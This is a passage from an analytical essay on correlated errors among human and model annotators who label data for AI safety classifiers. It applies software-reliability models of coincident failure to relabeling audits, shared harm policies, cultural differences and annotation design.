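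Some evidence suggests that the new labels are better on average. The same classifier, trained on the same prompts, had an average F1 score of 0.811 with the new labels, up from 0.800 with the old ones. The gain is small, and it does not show which of the roughly 350 changed labels were corrections.

The 27.5% comes from prompts selected for uncertainty, so it is not an error rate for WildGuardMix as a whole. In an audit of 500 items, Rao and colleagues found that the majority vote of human annotators matched GPT-4's label for prompt harmfulness 92% of the time. Voting removes some random mistakes that remain in AIMS, but the selection of uncertain prompts probably explains most of the gap between 92% and 72.5%.

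### Relabeling in other projects

Other projects that did not look for borderline cases also report high agreement. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two reviewers checked the same 128 sampled labels, and one approved all 128 and the other 127. They judged whether each label was correct and fitted its accompanying explanation, but people may approve a label they would not have chosen themselves.

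*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, used a stricter check. The original annotators used software that showed them a GPT model's suggestions. Three experts later labeled 200 examples without seeing the reference labels, and their majority label matched the reference on 94%. They matched on 98% of the examples where the right response was to refuse and on 90% of those where it was to proceed under constraints. The experts accepted more than one response for 16% of the examples that called for proceeding under constraints, so some of the mismatches are probably on contested examples.

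Relabeling can change many labels even when the old ones were sound. In *Protect* (2025), a language model changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly by clearing content that had been marked as failing. The researchers treat these changes as corrections. The system in *CourtGuard* (2026) gives one verdict for a whole exchange, while WildGuardMix labels harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals separately. An audit found that many of the label changes there came from this mismatch or from a different threshold for harm, rather than from annotation mistakes.

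| Project | Relabeled items | Source of the new labels | Old labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* | 128 sampled items | Two reviewers | 100% and 99% |
| *EmbodiSafety* | 200 examples, balanced by type of response | Majority of three experts | 94% |
| Rao and colleagues | 500 sampled items | Majority of annotators | 92% |
| *Protect* | Training data | Language model | About 79% |
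| *Paved with True Intents* | 1,275 uncertain prompts | Mostly one student per prompt | 72.5% |

These rates depend so much on how each project chose its items and labelers that they are weak evidence of which dataset has the best labels.

### Coincident failures among agreed labels

When two teams disagree on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, exactly one of them is wrong. Coincident failures, where both teams are wrong, therefore occur only on items where they agree.

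Let e₁ and e₂ be the two teams' error rates, d the share of items on which they disagree, and b the share on which both are wrong. Every disagreement contains one error and every coincident failure contains two, so

e₁ + e₂ = d + 2b

and therefore

b = (e₁ + e₂ − d) / 2

The disagreement rate alone gives only a minimum for the teams' average error rate. In AIMS, d is 27.5%, so the old and new labels have an average error rate of at least 13.75% on these prompts. If each set of labels is wrong on 14% of prompts, both are wrong on only 0.25%, far fewer than the 2% expected under independence. If each is wrong on 25%, both are wrong on 11.25%, nearly twice the 6.25% expected under independence. Both cases produce the same disagreement rate, so a manager who sees two teams disagree less than they used to cannot tell whether they are making fewer mistakes or sharing more of them.

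Even so, researchers commonly review only the disagreements. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabeled 32,460 items from nine safety datasets to build a benchmark. Three language models from different companies first labeled every item. The researchers accepted the models' label for the 20,133 items where all three agreed on both whether the item was safe and the categories of harm. Human annotators judged only the other 12,327.

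This saves a lot of work but leaves in place any mistake that all three models make. If just 2% of the unanimous labels are wrong, the benchmark contains about 400 wrong labels that nobody has checked, and a classifier that makes the same mistakes will be scored as correct on those items. The test set in *WildGuard* has a milder form of this weakness. Three annotators labeled each item, and the researchers then inspected the items on which the majority label differed from GPT-4's, but not those on which the two agreed and could both have been wrong.

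Outside experts could also check a random sample of the items the labelers agreed on. If they found no mistakes in 300 items, they could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the agreed labels were wrong by their standard.

*PlanGuard* (2026), a paper on the safety of multi-step robot plans, included such items in its check. Three language models labeled the training data by majority vote. Three experts then relabeled a random 1% without seeing the models' answers, and their consensus served as the reference. The majority vote was wrong on 4.0% of this sample. Judging by their F1 scores of 90 to 92, the individual models were each probably wrong on about 8 to 10%. If their errors were independent, the majority vote would have been wrong on only 2 to 3%.

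The project emphasizes that the disagreements were spread fairly evenly across the three models, each accounting for 28 to 42% of them. This is reassuring about each model individually, but not about items that all three got wrong. Still, the design is close to what research on human teams lacks.

### A Knight–Leveson test for labeling teams

None of these projects had several human teams label the same items and then compared all their labels with an outside reference. The larger part of DICES comes fairly close. According to Homan and colleagues, two pools of 96 raters rated the same 990 conversations in separate phases, with 13 people in both pools. One could count the disagreements between the pools' majority votes, but not their coincident failures, because these conversations have no expert safety labels.

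The 350 conversations do have expert labels, so a researcher could divide their 104 raters at random into artificial teams of five or nine and count how often two teams' votes are both wrong. Aroyo and colleagues suggest this kind of resampling for studying ordinary numbers of raters. It would take little work and would show how much the teams' errors overlap without any contact between them. It could not show what managers, training and discussion add, because artificial teams have none of their own.

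A full test could be modeled on the 1986 experiment, which used 27 programs. Perhaps eight teams would work from the same harm policy, each with its own recruitment, manager and quality checks, and each would deliver one final label per item. Two teams would be too few, because pairs of the 1986 programs differed widely in how often they failed together. Each team should train on its own practice items, just as each program in 1986 had its own acceptance tests.

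The items should be sampled at random from ordinary traffic, with suspicious kinds given a higher but known chance of selection. Choosing only prompts on which a classifier is uncertain, as AIMS did, would leave out harmful prompts that people and classifiers both confidently label harmless.

The hardest part is the reference, which should come from people who know something the teams do not, such as fluent speakers of the slang in a threat, or an investigator who knows what the seller behind an advertisement delivered. They should not see the teams' labels, and they should judge the items all teams agree on as well as the disputed ones. Items for which they find no settled answer belong in a separate analysis.

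The researchers would then compare the number of joint failures with the number expected under independence, separately for harmful and harmless items. The original test counted cases on which two or more programs failed. That count is less useful for labels, because labeling errors are so much more common that two of eight teams will often miss the same item by chance. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 harmful items if the teams resemble those in the invented labeling example, where each team misses 5.1%.

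| Teams that miss the same item | Items expected if independent | Items expected in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 59 | 87 |
| Three or more | 6 | 65 |
| Five or more | 0.02 | 27 |

For items that at least two teams miss, z is about 3.7, which is enough to reject independence but far below the 100 that Knight and Leveson reported. The number of items that three or more teams miss is about ten times what independence predicts. The last row is the most useful to a developer because it covers the harmful items that a majority vote of all eight teams would get wrong.

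If half the teams used a different method, the same data would also show whether mixing methods reduces joint misses, and on which items.

Such a test would not be especially expensive. The students who labeled AIMS took a median of 57 seconds per prompt, including the sentence about the user's intent. At that speed, eight teams with three annotators for each of 2,000 items would need about 760 hours of labeling, plus the cost of managers and the reference. They would produce 48,000 individual labels, a little over half as many as NVIDIA collected for *Aegis2.0*.

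## Errors that come from a shared policy or a shared culture

The eight teams in the proposed test would have separate managers and training but would all apply the same harm policy. If one of its rules is wrong, all eight can mislabel the same items even if everyone labels carefully. Teams recruited from one country or through one website may also share assumptions about what counts as harm.

### One cause that affects every team

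The Eckhardt–Lee model treats teams as separate draws from one population. An earlier example broke this assumption by giving two teams the same manager, whose explanation of a rule could be good or poor. Salako and Strigini give a general formula for such cases. Let C be the shared cause, for instance the policy that a developer ends up adopting out of several possible drafts, and let θ(x, C) be the probability that a team mislabels item x under that policy. Once the policy has a definite wording, separate teams still fail independently on a single item, so both fail with probability θ(x, C)². Averaging over the possible policies gives

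P(both fail on x) = (mean of θ(x, C))² + Var(θ(x, C))

The mean and the variance are taken over the cause C, while the item x stays fixed. This is the Eckhardt–Lee derivation with the cause varying instead of the item. Salako remarks that an input is conceptually just another influence common to both teams.

The invented labeling example shows the size of the effect. In that example, a team misses 60% of the misleading items, which are disguised drug advertisements. Suppose half of the policies a developer might write explain these advertisements well and lead a team to miss 25% of them, while the other half explain them badly and lead a team to miss 95%. The average miss rate is still 60%.

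| Policy | One team misses | Both teams miss |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Bad explanation | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Average, one policy for both teams | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Average, a separately written policy for each team | 5.1% | 2.0% |

Of the 2.5%, the product rule accounts for 0.26 percentage points, differences in average difficulty between items for 1.73, and uncertainty about the shared policy for 0.49. The 2.5% is an average over the two policies, but each developer works under only one of them. Under the good policy, the second team catches almost four fifths of what the first team misses, and under the bad one it catches only about a third.

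Once the developer has chosen a policy, C is fixed and the last term drops out of the formula. The difficulty function then includes the policy's effect, just as it includes the effect of the similar schooling discussed earlier. This changes how the formula describes joint failures but not how many occur.

Teams that work under the same policy are in effect drawn from a narrower population, all the teams that might work under that policy. If the policy contains a clear mistake, nearly all of them will make it. Suppose a rule exempts advertisements for party supplies, and 95% of teams would therefore label a certain disguised advertisement harmless. Two teams would then both miss it 90% of the time. Better training makes this worse, because only teams that misapply the rule get the label right. If 99% of teams apply it correctly, even ten teams will all miss the advertisement 90% of the time.

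The developer cannot estimate the variance over C from these teams, however many there are, because they all worked under the same value of C.

### When a shared influence helps

Salako and Strigini use "decoupling" to mean replacing a random influence that two teams share with two separately drawn influences of the same kind. For example, each team could get its own randomly generated practice items instead of a common set. Their main result is that decoupling never raises the expected joint failure rate of teams that work in the same way. Teams that use different methods also benefit, provided that the shared influence tends to help or hurt both at once. A changed delivery date is such an influence, since less time makes most tasks harder for everyone.

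Decoupling is different from removing the influence. Two software teams could avoid sharing test cases by not testing at all, but both programs would be worse. Likewise, a developer who gives two labeling teams no policy removes a common source of error but adds many separate ones.

A shared clarification can reduce how often each team misses a harmful item on average, yet make it more likely that both teams miss the same one. Suppose two teams each interpret an unclear rule for themselves and miss a certain kind of harmful item 30% of the time. A clarification sent to both teams by the developer would lower each team's miss rate to 5% if it is right but raise it to 95% if it is wrong.

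| Chance that the clarification is right | One team misses | Both teams miss |
|---|---|---|
| No clarification | 30% | 9% |
| 80% | 23% | 18% |
| 95% | 10% | 5% |

The clarification helps a single team if it is right more than 72% of the time, but it helps a one-out-of-two system only if it is right more than about 90%. A developer who judges clarifications by their effect on each team's accuracy will therefore issue some that make the combined system worse.

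Labeling projects routinely issue such clarifications. *PAM* (2025), which trains moderation filters for different policies, recruited nine annotators in Egypt, Sudan and Syria. In a pilot, annotators tended to confuse a reply's general quality with its compliance with the policy, and they penalized replies for faults in the prompt. The researchers then used a messaging channel to give clarifications and feedback throughout the study. Correcting these misunderstandings probably helped, but a wrong answer on that channel would also have reached every annotator.

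Some deliberate dependence can also reduce joint failures. Suppose two labeling methods miss an item 10% and 50% of the time, as in the earlier example with one manager, and nobody knows which method is better for that item. As before, both teams miss the item 9% of the time if each picks a method by its own coin toss, and 13% of the time if the second team copies the first. But if the manager waits for the first team to pick and gives the second team the other method, both miss it only 5% of the time. Each team misses the item 30% of the time in all three cases.

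Assigning different methods in advance, known as forced diversity, would achieve the same result here. Salako and Strigini suggest that managers could go further by adjusting one team's process during the work to keep it as different as possible from the other's. The manager would have to communicate with both teams to do this. Their theorems show which of two arrangements is better under stated conditions, but not by how much, and cover only one-out-of-two systems. Salako and Strigini have no general rule for questions that the teams themselves raise.

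### Mistakes in specifications and in harm policies

Software experiments give some idea of how often shared instructions cause shared faults. Bishop describes an experiment at the German nuclear research center KFK, in which three teams programmed a reactor shutdown system. The specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed 91% of the other faults but only two of the 12 specification faults. Quality checks on labels may have a similar weakness, because an auditor who checks labels against the harm policy will approve every label that correctly applies a bad rule.

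In another experiment, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote reactor protection programs under good quality control. All the faults that appeared when the researchers compared the programs came from omissions and ambiguities in the specification. Five of these faults occurred in only one program, and two in two programs. Ambiguous instructions do not always produce common errors, because people may resolve the ambiguity differently. Their disagreement then makes the problem visible, whereas people following a clear but mistaken instruction have no reason to differ.

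*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) shows that ambiguity in a shared policy can lead to disagreement among the models applying it. Three models judged whether 5,000 replies complied with OpenAI's published specification for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the replies as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. Each pair of judges agreed on 68 to 77% of the replies. The paper attributes most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the principles rather than oversight. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which summarizes this work, adds that strong disagreement among models' responses to difficult scenarios predicted contradictions and ambiguities in the specification. Agreement does not show that a specification is sound, however, because models may agree on a rule that is clear but wrong.

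Bishop considers it uncertain whether writing more than one specification helps avoid common specification faults, and warns that the specifications may not be equivalent. In the experiments, more formal notation reduced omissions and ambiguities, as did a procedure in which a coordinator sent every correction to all teams and checked that they had acted on it. In the UCLA flight control experiment, which used this procedure, only two of 93 faults were common faults related to the specification. One came from illegible text and the other from a team's failure to respond to a change. The next experiment of this kind found no specification faults after acceptance testing.

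This procedure depends heavily on the quality of the first draft. Teams in the NASA experiment asked an average of 150 questions each, while teams in the later experiment asked 11, and answering 150 questions per team can easily overload a coordinator. It would be sensible to record which rules in a harm policy draw the most questions, since annotators will probably read those rules differently.

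### Models of individual annotators

A developer who finds a disagreement still has to work out its cause, which may be a misread task, ambiguous wording or differing values. Oesterling and colleagues developed *annotator policy models* at Apple to distinguish these causes. Each model predicts one annotator's labels from the content of the items, using rules simple enough for a person to read.

They first had GPT-4o list everything relevant to safety in the texts of BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and replies. Merging similar entries left 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". An automatic procedure then marked about ten concepts as present in each text. For each annotator, they fitted one of two kinds of model. The first adds up weights for the concepts present and predicts "unsafe" if the total is high enough. The second uses rules such as "unsafe if the text mentions both A and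 B, or mentions C". In both, a concept can only count toward "unsafe", because people can more easily list what makes a text dangerous than everything that makes it safe.

The researchers tested whether the method could detect a known difference by instructing one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The fitted models correctly showed that the first copy relied on drug-related concepts and the second on weapon-related concepts.

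Oesterling and colleagues report an accuracy above 80% in predicting language models' labels on BeaverTails, but this holds for only three of the five models they tested. Accuracy for the other two was between 71 and 76%. Accuracy in predicting the dataset's original human labels was about 90%. Every pair of models disagreed on roughly 10 to 20% of BeaverTails items. The researchers suggest that relabeling the dataset with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels, but they extrapolate this from disagreements between models.

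Oesterling and colleagues also fitted a model to each human rater of the 350 DICES conversations and compared it with a model of the expert labels. Some raters misread the task. They judged the whole conversation instead of only the chatbot's last reply, so they called a safe reply unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The guidelines did not clearly settle either case. Disagreements caused by differing values are harder to isolate. Millennial raters were more likely than older ones to object when the chatbot answered a flat-Earth argument kindly and then changed the subject, but they may also have read the guidelines differently. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

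Clearer instructions can correct a misread task, and better wording can fix an ambiguous rule. Neither will make people with different values agree, although a strict policy may make them give the same label.

All three patterns the researchers describe in the raters' behavior are false alarms by the expert standard. The researchers found them by looking for rules in a rater's model that were missing from the experts' model. But the crowd's errors on these conversations were mostly missed harm, which would show up as rules that the experts' model has and the raters' models lack. If the experts also miss a danger, comparing the models won't reveal it. A danger that GPT-4o never listed as a concept may not appear in anyone's model.

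### Why developers use one policy

Despite these problems, there are good reasons not to give each labeling team its own policy. *CoPE* (2025) explains that on large platforms, frontline reviewers and automated systems make the vast majority of moderation decisions, and the reviewers have little discretion. Their policies are meant to be black-and-white codes, so that different reviewers reach the same decision and a classifier can learn to predict it. Specialists who know the platform's wider aims can handle exceptions, but they have time for only a tiny fraction of cases.

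Consistency matters to users as well, since two people who post the same thing can reasonably expect the same result. A single policy also makes it easier to hold a developer accountable. Users can ask which rule a blocked post broke, and outside auditors can check whether the developer applies its published rules. With two policies in a one-out-of-two system, the developer in effect enforces whichever policy is stricter on each point. Nobody wrote or approved that combination, and it may prohibit much more than either policy alone.

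A developer can keep one policy but give each team its own manager to explain the rules, its own practice items and its own channel for questions. By Salako and Strigini's first result, this should reduce joint failures if the separate explanations are as good on average as a common one would be. It would not correct a mistake in the policy itself.

Many projects standardize labeling even when they recruit groups with different backgrounds. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) used separate groups of native speakers to label tweets in English, Urdu and Spanish. The researchers translated one guideline into all three languages and trained the groups together so that they would share an understanding of hate speech. All three groups also labeled 510 tweets in English translation. This makes the labels easier to compare, but it means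 the groups share a guideline, a training session and any loss of nuance in translation.

### Annotators inside and outside a targeted group

Annotators' backgrounds can affect their labels even when they all answer the same question. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 toxicity ratings of 6,822 machine-generated social media posts about eight groups, such as Muslims, women and Asian people. Most posts came with an invented conversation around them. Each post received six ratings of whether it would be toxic to the group it was about, three from members of that group (insiders) and three from other people (outsiders).

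Insiders and outsiders gave different labels to 27.5% of the posts. Overall, outsiders called posts toxic more often than insiders did, but the direction depended on the group:

| Posts about | More common difference |
|---|---|
| Women, LGBTQ+, Jewish or Black people | Outsiders see harm where insiders do not |
| Asian people | Outsiders miss harm that insiders see |
| Latino, Mexican or Muslim people | Both about equally common |

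The researchers suggest that Americans may have become especially sensitive about some of these groups, which leads outsiders to overestimate harm.

Much of the 27.5% probably reflects the small number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha averaged about 0.36. At that level of agreement, if the average rater calls 40% of posts toxic and difficulty varies smoothly across posts, two panels of three from a single population would disagree on roughly 23% of posts. The direction of the differences is better evidence that background matters, because chance would not make outsiders consistently stricter about some groups and more lenient about others. Suvarna and colleagues also found statistically significant differences in the ratings themselves.

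Opposite tendencies can prevent joint errors. Bishop describes pairs of faults in the reactor protection programs where one program's wrong output was always 1 and the other's was always 0, so the two never failed together. Likewise, a team whose only errors are false alarms and a team whose only errors are missed harms can never both be wrong about the same item. But a one-out-of-two system of these teams would keep all of the first team's false alarms.

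Suvarna and colleagues treat the insiders' label as correct, which is reasonable for a question about what is toxic to that group. They trained the same classifier on each set of labels and tested it against the insiders' judgments. It matched those judgments on 75.2% of posts after training on insiders' labels and on 72.3% after training on outsiders' labels, a difference of about 19 of the 669 test posts. Because insiders are right by definition, the data cannot contain a joint error. A new coded insult that neither group recognizes would count as harmless.

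All 828 annotators lived in the United States, were fluent in English, and worked through one recruitment website, Prolific. Insiders and outsiders could therefore disagree on a quarter of the posts and still have much in common.

### Ratings from different countries

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched existing data for differences between countries. Among 1,062 candidate records, they found only eight safety datasets that reported both where raters came from and other characteristics, such as age and gender. The raters' tasks included rating comments for offensiveness, judging a chatbot's replies and checking generated images for harm.

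They sorted countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, then fitted statistical models in which a rating depends on the item, the individual rater and the rater's zone. Adding the zone significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, but on average it reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only about 5%, roughly as much as age, gender and ethnicity did together. A rater's zone therefore helps predict how strict that rater is likely to be, but most of the variation is between individuals within a zone.

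In another analysis, Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries into four quadrants by whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if raters from exactly one quadrant would probably call it unsafe, so that leaving out that quadrant would change the label to "safe". In the four largest comparisons, 11 to 14% of items were culturally sensitive. One was a comment expressing disgust with the Catholic Church. All five raters from one quadrant called the comment harmful, and none of the eight from another did. The quadrant of traditional countries that emphasize survival was most often the only one to label an item unsafe, for example on 289 of the 485 sensitive items in a large dataset of offensive comments.

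These percentages depend heavily on the cutoff. An item counts as culturally sensitive if the estimated probability that only one quadrant finds it unsafe is above 50%. Raising the cutoff to 70% reduces the overall share to about 3%. Chance can also make an item count when it has few raters. If an item has three raters from each of two quadrants, and all six have the same one-in-three chance of calling it unsafe, the method would still classify it as culturally sensitive about 19% of the time. The main datasets average 26 to 52 raters per item, so chance should matter less there, but some quadrants contribute only a few of those raters.

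Even with these reservations, the results are a good reason to recruit annotators in more than one part of the world. In a one-out-of-two system, a team from a missing quadrant could catch harm that the first team's culture treats as acceptable. Whether the system should block something that only one culture finds harmful is a separate question about who decides the right label.

### Differences on some items and shared errors on others

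Groups that often disagree can still share blind spots, because their average ratings can differ even when they respond to the same features in the same way. *CompanionSim* (2026) provides an example from outside harm labeling. People in India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States rated chatbot conversations. Average ratings differed substantially between countries, and Nigeria's were the highest. But when a chatbot claimed to have a personal relationship, for example, the effect on ratings did not differ significantly between countries.

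Groups can also differ on one kind of item and fail together on another. Suppose that teams from two countries label 1,000 harmful items. Each team misses 1% of the clear ones. Each misses 5% of the insults from its own country and 80% of those from the other. Neither has heard of a new kind of scam, and each misses 95% of those messages.

| Kind of item | Items | Teams disagree | Both teams miss |
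|---|---|---|---|
| Clear harm | 870 | 17 | 0.1 |
| Local insults | 100 | 77 | 4 |
| New scam | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| All | 1,000 | 97 | 31 |

The teams disagree on 97 items, almost 10% of the total, mostly because they know different insults. Reviewing these disagreements will produce valuable corrections, but only about three of them concern the scam that causes most of the joint misses. Adding a third team from a third country, which misses 80% of both sets of insults and 95% of the scam messages, reduces the number of items that every team misses only from 31 to 29.

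The formula for a shared cause explains why surveys of annotators can miss an error that all cultures in the survey share. If C is culture, a survey can estimate how much θ(x, C) varies among those cultures. When that variation is large, some groups must be wrong about the item, assuming it has a correct label. When it is zero, either all groups are right or all are wrong, and the ratings look the same in both cases. Adding a culture helps only if its members see something that the others do not. People in very different countries may still use the same recruitment website, follow the same policy, and lack the facts that would reveal the harm.

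Selecting items by disagreement can build shared errors into the next system. Saakyan and colleagues trained language models to identify culturally sensitive items so that developers could send them to a more varied group of people. The models did this moderately well, with F1 scores of about 0.7 out of 1. The training examples of safe content were 485 items that every available quadrant had called safe. Any harmful item that these quadrants all missed would have entered the training data labeled as safe, and the resulting models would be less likely to flag similar items for review.

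## Experiments that change how people label

Besides changing who labels by recruiting in more countries, a developer can change how people label, as forced diversity requires. Researchers have varied the instructions, the questions, the amount of context and the expertise of annotators. These variations serve forced diversity only if they change which items people get wrong.

### Strictness, agreement and the choice of mistakes

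A new labeling method can change how strict annotators are on average, how much they agree with one another, and which items they mislabel. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, where they split the variation in labels into sources such as item difficulty, annotator bias and noise from the situation.

Making a new labeling method stricter does not necessarily make its mistakes different from the old method's. If the new method lowers the miss rate by the same number of percentage points on every harmful item, the covariance between the two methods' miss rates stays the same. The two teams together will miss fewer harmful items, but the new team will probably also flag more harmless ones, and the developer could have achieved much the same effect by telling the old team to be stricter.

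Lower agreement can reduce the covariance, but the reduction is useless if it comes from random mistakes. Suppose the second team in the invented labeling example starts labeling 20% of items by coin toss. The covariance falls by a fifth, but the share of harmful items that both teams miss rises from 1.99% to 2.10%, because the second team now misses 14% of harmful items instead of 5%. A method has to move the mistakes to other items to lower the covariance usefully.

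### Detailed rules and personal judgment

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 crowd workers into three groups of 20. All the workers labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Earlier annotators had split two to one on every tweet. The first group said whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful. The second group received detailed guidelines and said whether a tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the second group's question with only a short definition.

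| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ | Share of the less common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 | about 20% |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | about 20% |
| Detailed rules | 93.7% | 0.78 | about 17% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because κ corrects for chance agreement, which depends on how common each answer is. The calculation doesn't show whether the less common answer was "hateful". If the less common answer was the same in all three groups, the rules greatly increased agreement but hardly changed average strictness.

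Such agreement can make errors more alike. To illustrate this with invented error rates and the real disagreement rates, suppose that people using personal judgment mislabel 20% of the tweets. They disagree on 26%, so two of them are both wrong on about 7% (the error rate minus half the disagreement rate). Now suppose that the detailed rules cut each person's error rate to 10%. People following those rules disagree on only 6%, so two of them are still both wrong on about 7%. In this example, the rules halve each person's error rate but don't change how often two people are both wrong.

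The personal-judgment and short-definition groups did not differ systematically in which tweets their members disagreed about, so rewording the question without adding rules probably did not create a new method of labeling. This is only indirect evidence about whether the instructions changed which tweets people got wrong. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other call a tweet hateful, both groups are equally divided, even though their majorities chose opposite labels. Röttger and colleagues had no reference labels, so they could not compare the groups' errors.

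A more structured question may also raise agreement. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, first asked ten annotators whether German TikTok comments were anti-immigrant, and κ was 0.175. They then split this into two questions: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Krippendorff's alpha on 200 comments was 0.49. Some of the improvement may be due to the change of annotators, because the project recruited new ones for this version and dropped two of the eight, one for agreeing too little with the others.

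### Facts, rules and the layout of the screen

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four fictional codes, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartments and forum comments. Each code banned three features, such as obscene language, and came with 2,000 images or comments to label. Some crowd workers saw only the list of features and said which were present in each item, and the researchers counted any feature marked present as a violation. Others saw the code and said whether the item broke it. Twenty people labeled each item in each condition.

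Asking about facts produced more violations than asking for a judgment, although the two questions should logically give the same result. The difference was less than 8 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong judgment could harm someone. The difference remained when the researchers told the fact-finders what the judgment was for.

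This is mostly a change in strictness. The researchers also tested each item separately and found significant differences for 38% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. At the 5% significance level they used, chance alone could produce that many. Adding context to the fact questions raised the figure for comments to only about 10%. Forum comments are the closest of the four settings to safety labeling, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that these two questions would lead teams to make different mistakes.

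Breaking a judgment into parts can make it less strict. When Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label about 26,000 comments, it labeled 30.2% anti-immigrant when asked one question and 21.8% when asked two. The contrast with the fictional codes experiment may arise because both answers had to be "yes" here, while one "yes" was enough there.

Other features of the question also affect how people label. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), most annotators of generated images rated the harm to themselves lower than the harm to others. In a pilot for *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), which covers comments on LGBTQ+ news, raters agreed less with two labels to choose from than with four.

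The layout of the screen also affects labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts for labeling 3,000 tweets, all with the same definitions. Annotators found hate speech in 26.8% of cases when one screen covered both hate speech and offensive language, and in 33.5% when they checked their whole batch for hate speech first. The researchers then took the majority label of three annotators for each layout, and alpha between the layouts' hate speech labels ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. The layout doesn't account for all of this disagreement, because two panels of three would often disagree even with the same layout, and the study had no second panel for comparison. Agreement with the other layouts was lowest when people judged hate speech last, perhaps because they were tired after up to 50 judgments about offensive language.

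Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, measured such a baseline for language models. Seven models labeled the same tweets under 12 task designs, three times each. Median κ was 0.91 between repeated runs of one design and 0.76 between designs, so the design changed individual labels. Some of this difference again reflects strictness, since presenting six tweets at once lowered the share labeled offensive by 5.9 percentage points. Design effects found in people also do not carry over to models. Asking about both kinds of language together lowered the offensive share by 6.0 points for people but raised it by 2.7 points for models.

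### Thinking about experience or intent first

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, asked 104 people to rate the harm in ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Sixty of them first read a short scenario and discussed their own experience of the topic with a chatbot, which gave them a written summary to keep beside them as they worked. This group rated the harm at 3.12 out of 5 on average, against 2.78 in the control group, and its members agreed less with one another (alpha was 0.07, compared with 0.11 in the control group).

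Munir and colleagues think agreement was lower because the conversation brought out different readings in different people. But ratings for 25 of the 30 posts shifted toward more harm, and with only 12 to 36 ratings per post in each condition, chance could easily account for the other five. Annotators may also have inferred from the conversation that the researchers expected them to find harm.

The reasons people gave also changed. Among 24 people recruited because they had no direct experience of the topic, explanations that drew on lived experience were about 38 percentage points more common after the conversation. In the 1986 software experiment, programmers who made quite different errors still failed on the same inputs, so a change in people's reasoning is weak evidence that they now make mistakes on different items.

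For *Paved with True Intents*, students wrote down the user's intent before choosing a label, which seems like a larger change of method. The project had no control group and also changed the labeling team, so its results cannot show what this step contributed.

### Adding the conversation

Adding context gives the clearest example of labels changing on particular items while average strictness stays the same. In the toxicity project by Suvarna and colleagues, annotators first rated posts alone and then with an invented comment before and after. They labeled 40.0% of the posts toxic each time. But with context, labels tended to change from harmless to toxic for posts about Muslims, women or Black people, and from toxic to harmless for posts about the other five groups.

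This does not show that people made different mistakes. GPT-4o wrote one harmful and one benign conversation for each post, and a new conversation can change what a post means. If the correct label changes along with the annotators' label, nobody has made a mistake in either condition. The same problem applies to *CASE-Bench*, in which context had a highly significant effect on safety judgments, because the contexts were meant to change the answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page lists 450 harmful-looking queries, each with a safe and an unsafe context, and about 21 annotators per item.

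Someone who reads only one message from a real conversation lacks information about what it meant. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes an experiment by Pavlopoulos and colleagues on 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Showing annotators the title and the previous comment changed 5% of the labels, or about a dozen, mostly from harmless to toxic. Context seems to matter only occasionally for ordinary comments. It probably matters more in conversations with a chatbot, where a user can spread a harmful request over several messages.

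### Experts and crowd workers

Hakimi and colleagues also had an expert relabel 120 of the TikTok comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 78 of the 81 comments where the crowd was unanimous, but on only 28 of the 39 where it was split. Most of the disagreements were therefore on comments that a second crowd team might have questioned anyway. The three unanimous comments are more interesting because comparing crowd teams would be unlikely to expose them, but three comments and one expert are little evidence. In the DICES chatbot conversations, by contrast, the experts often differed from the crowd, usually because the crowd had missed harm.

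*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental health experts who tested AI safety also disagreed with one another, along the lines of their clinical philosophies. Two experts from different schools might therefore make a more varied pair than an expert and a crowd worker. Language models differ from both groups, at least in strictness. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), ChatGPT flagged more comments than either experts or crowd workers, and it agreed with the experts less than the crowd did.

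None of these comparisons can measure overlapping errors as long as the expert's label counts as correct. Somebody else has to supply the reference.

### Two pairs of methods worth testing

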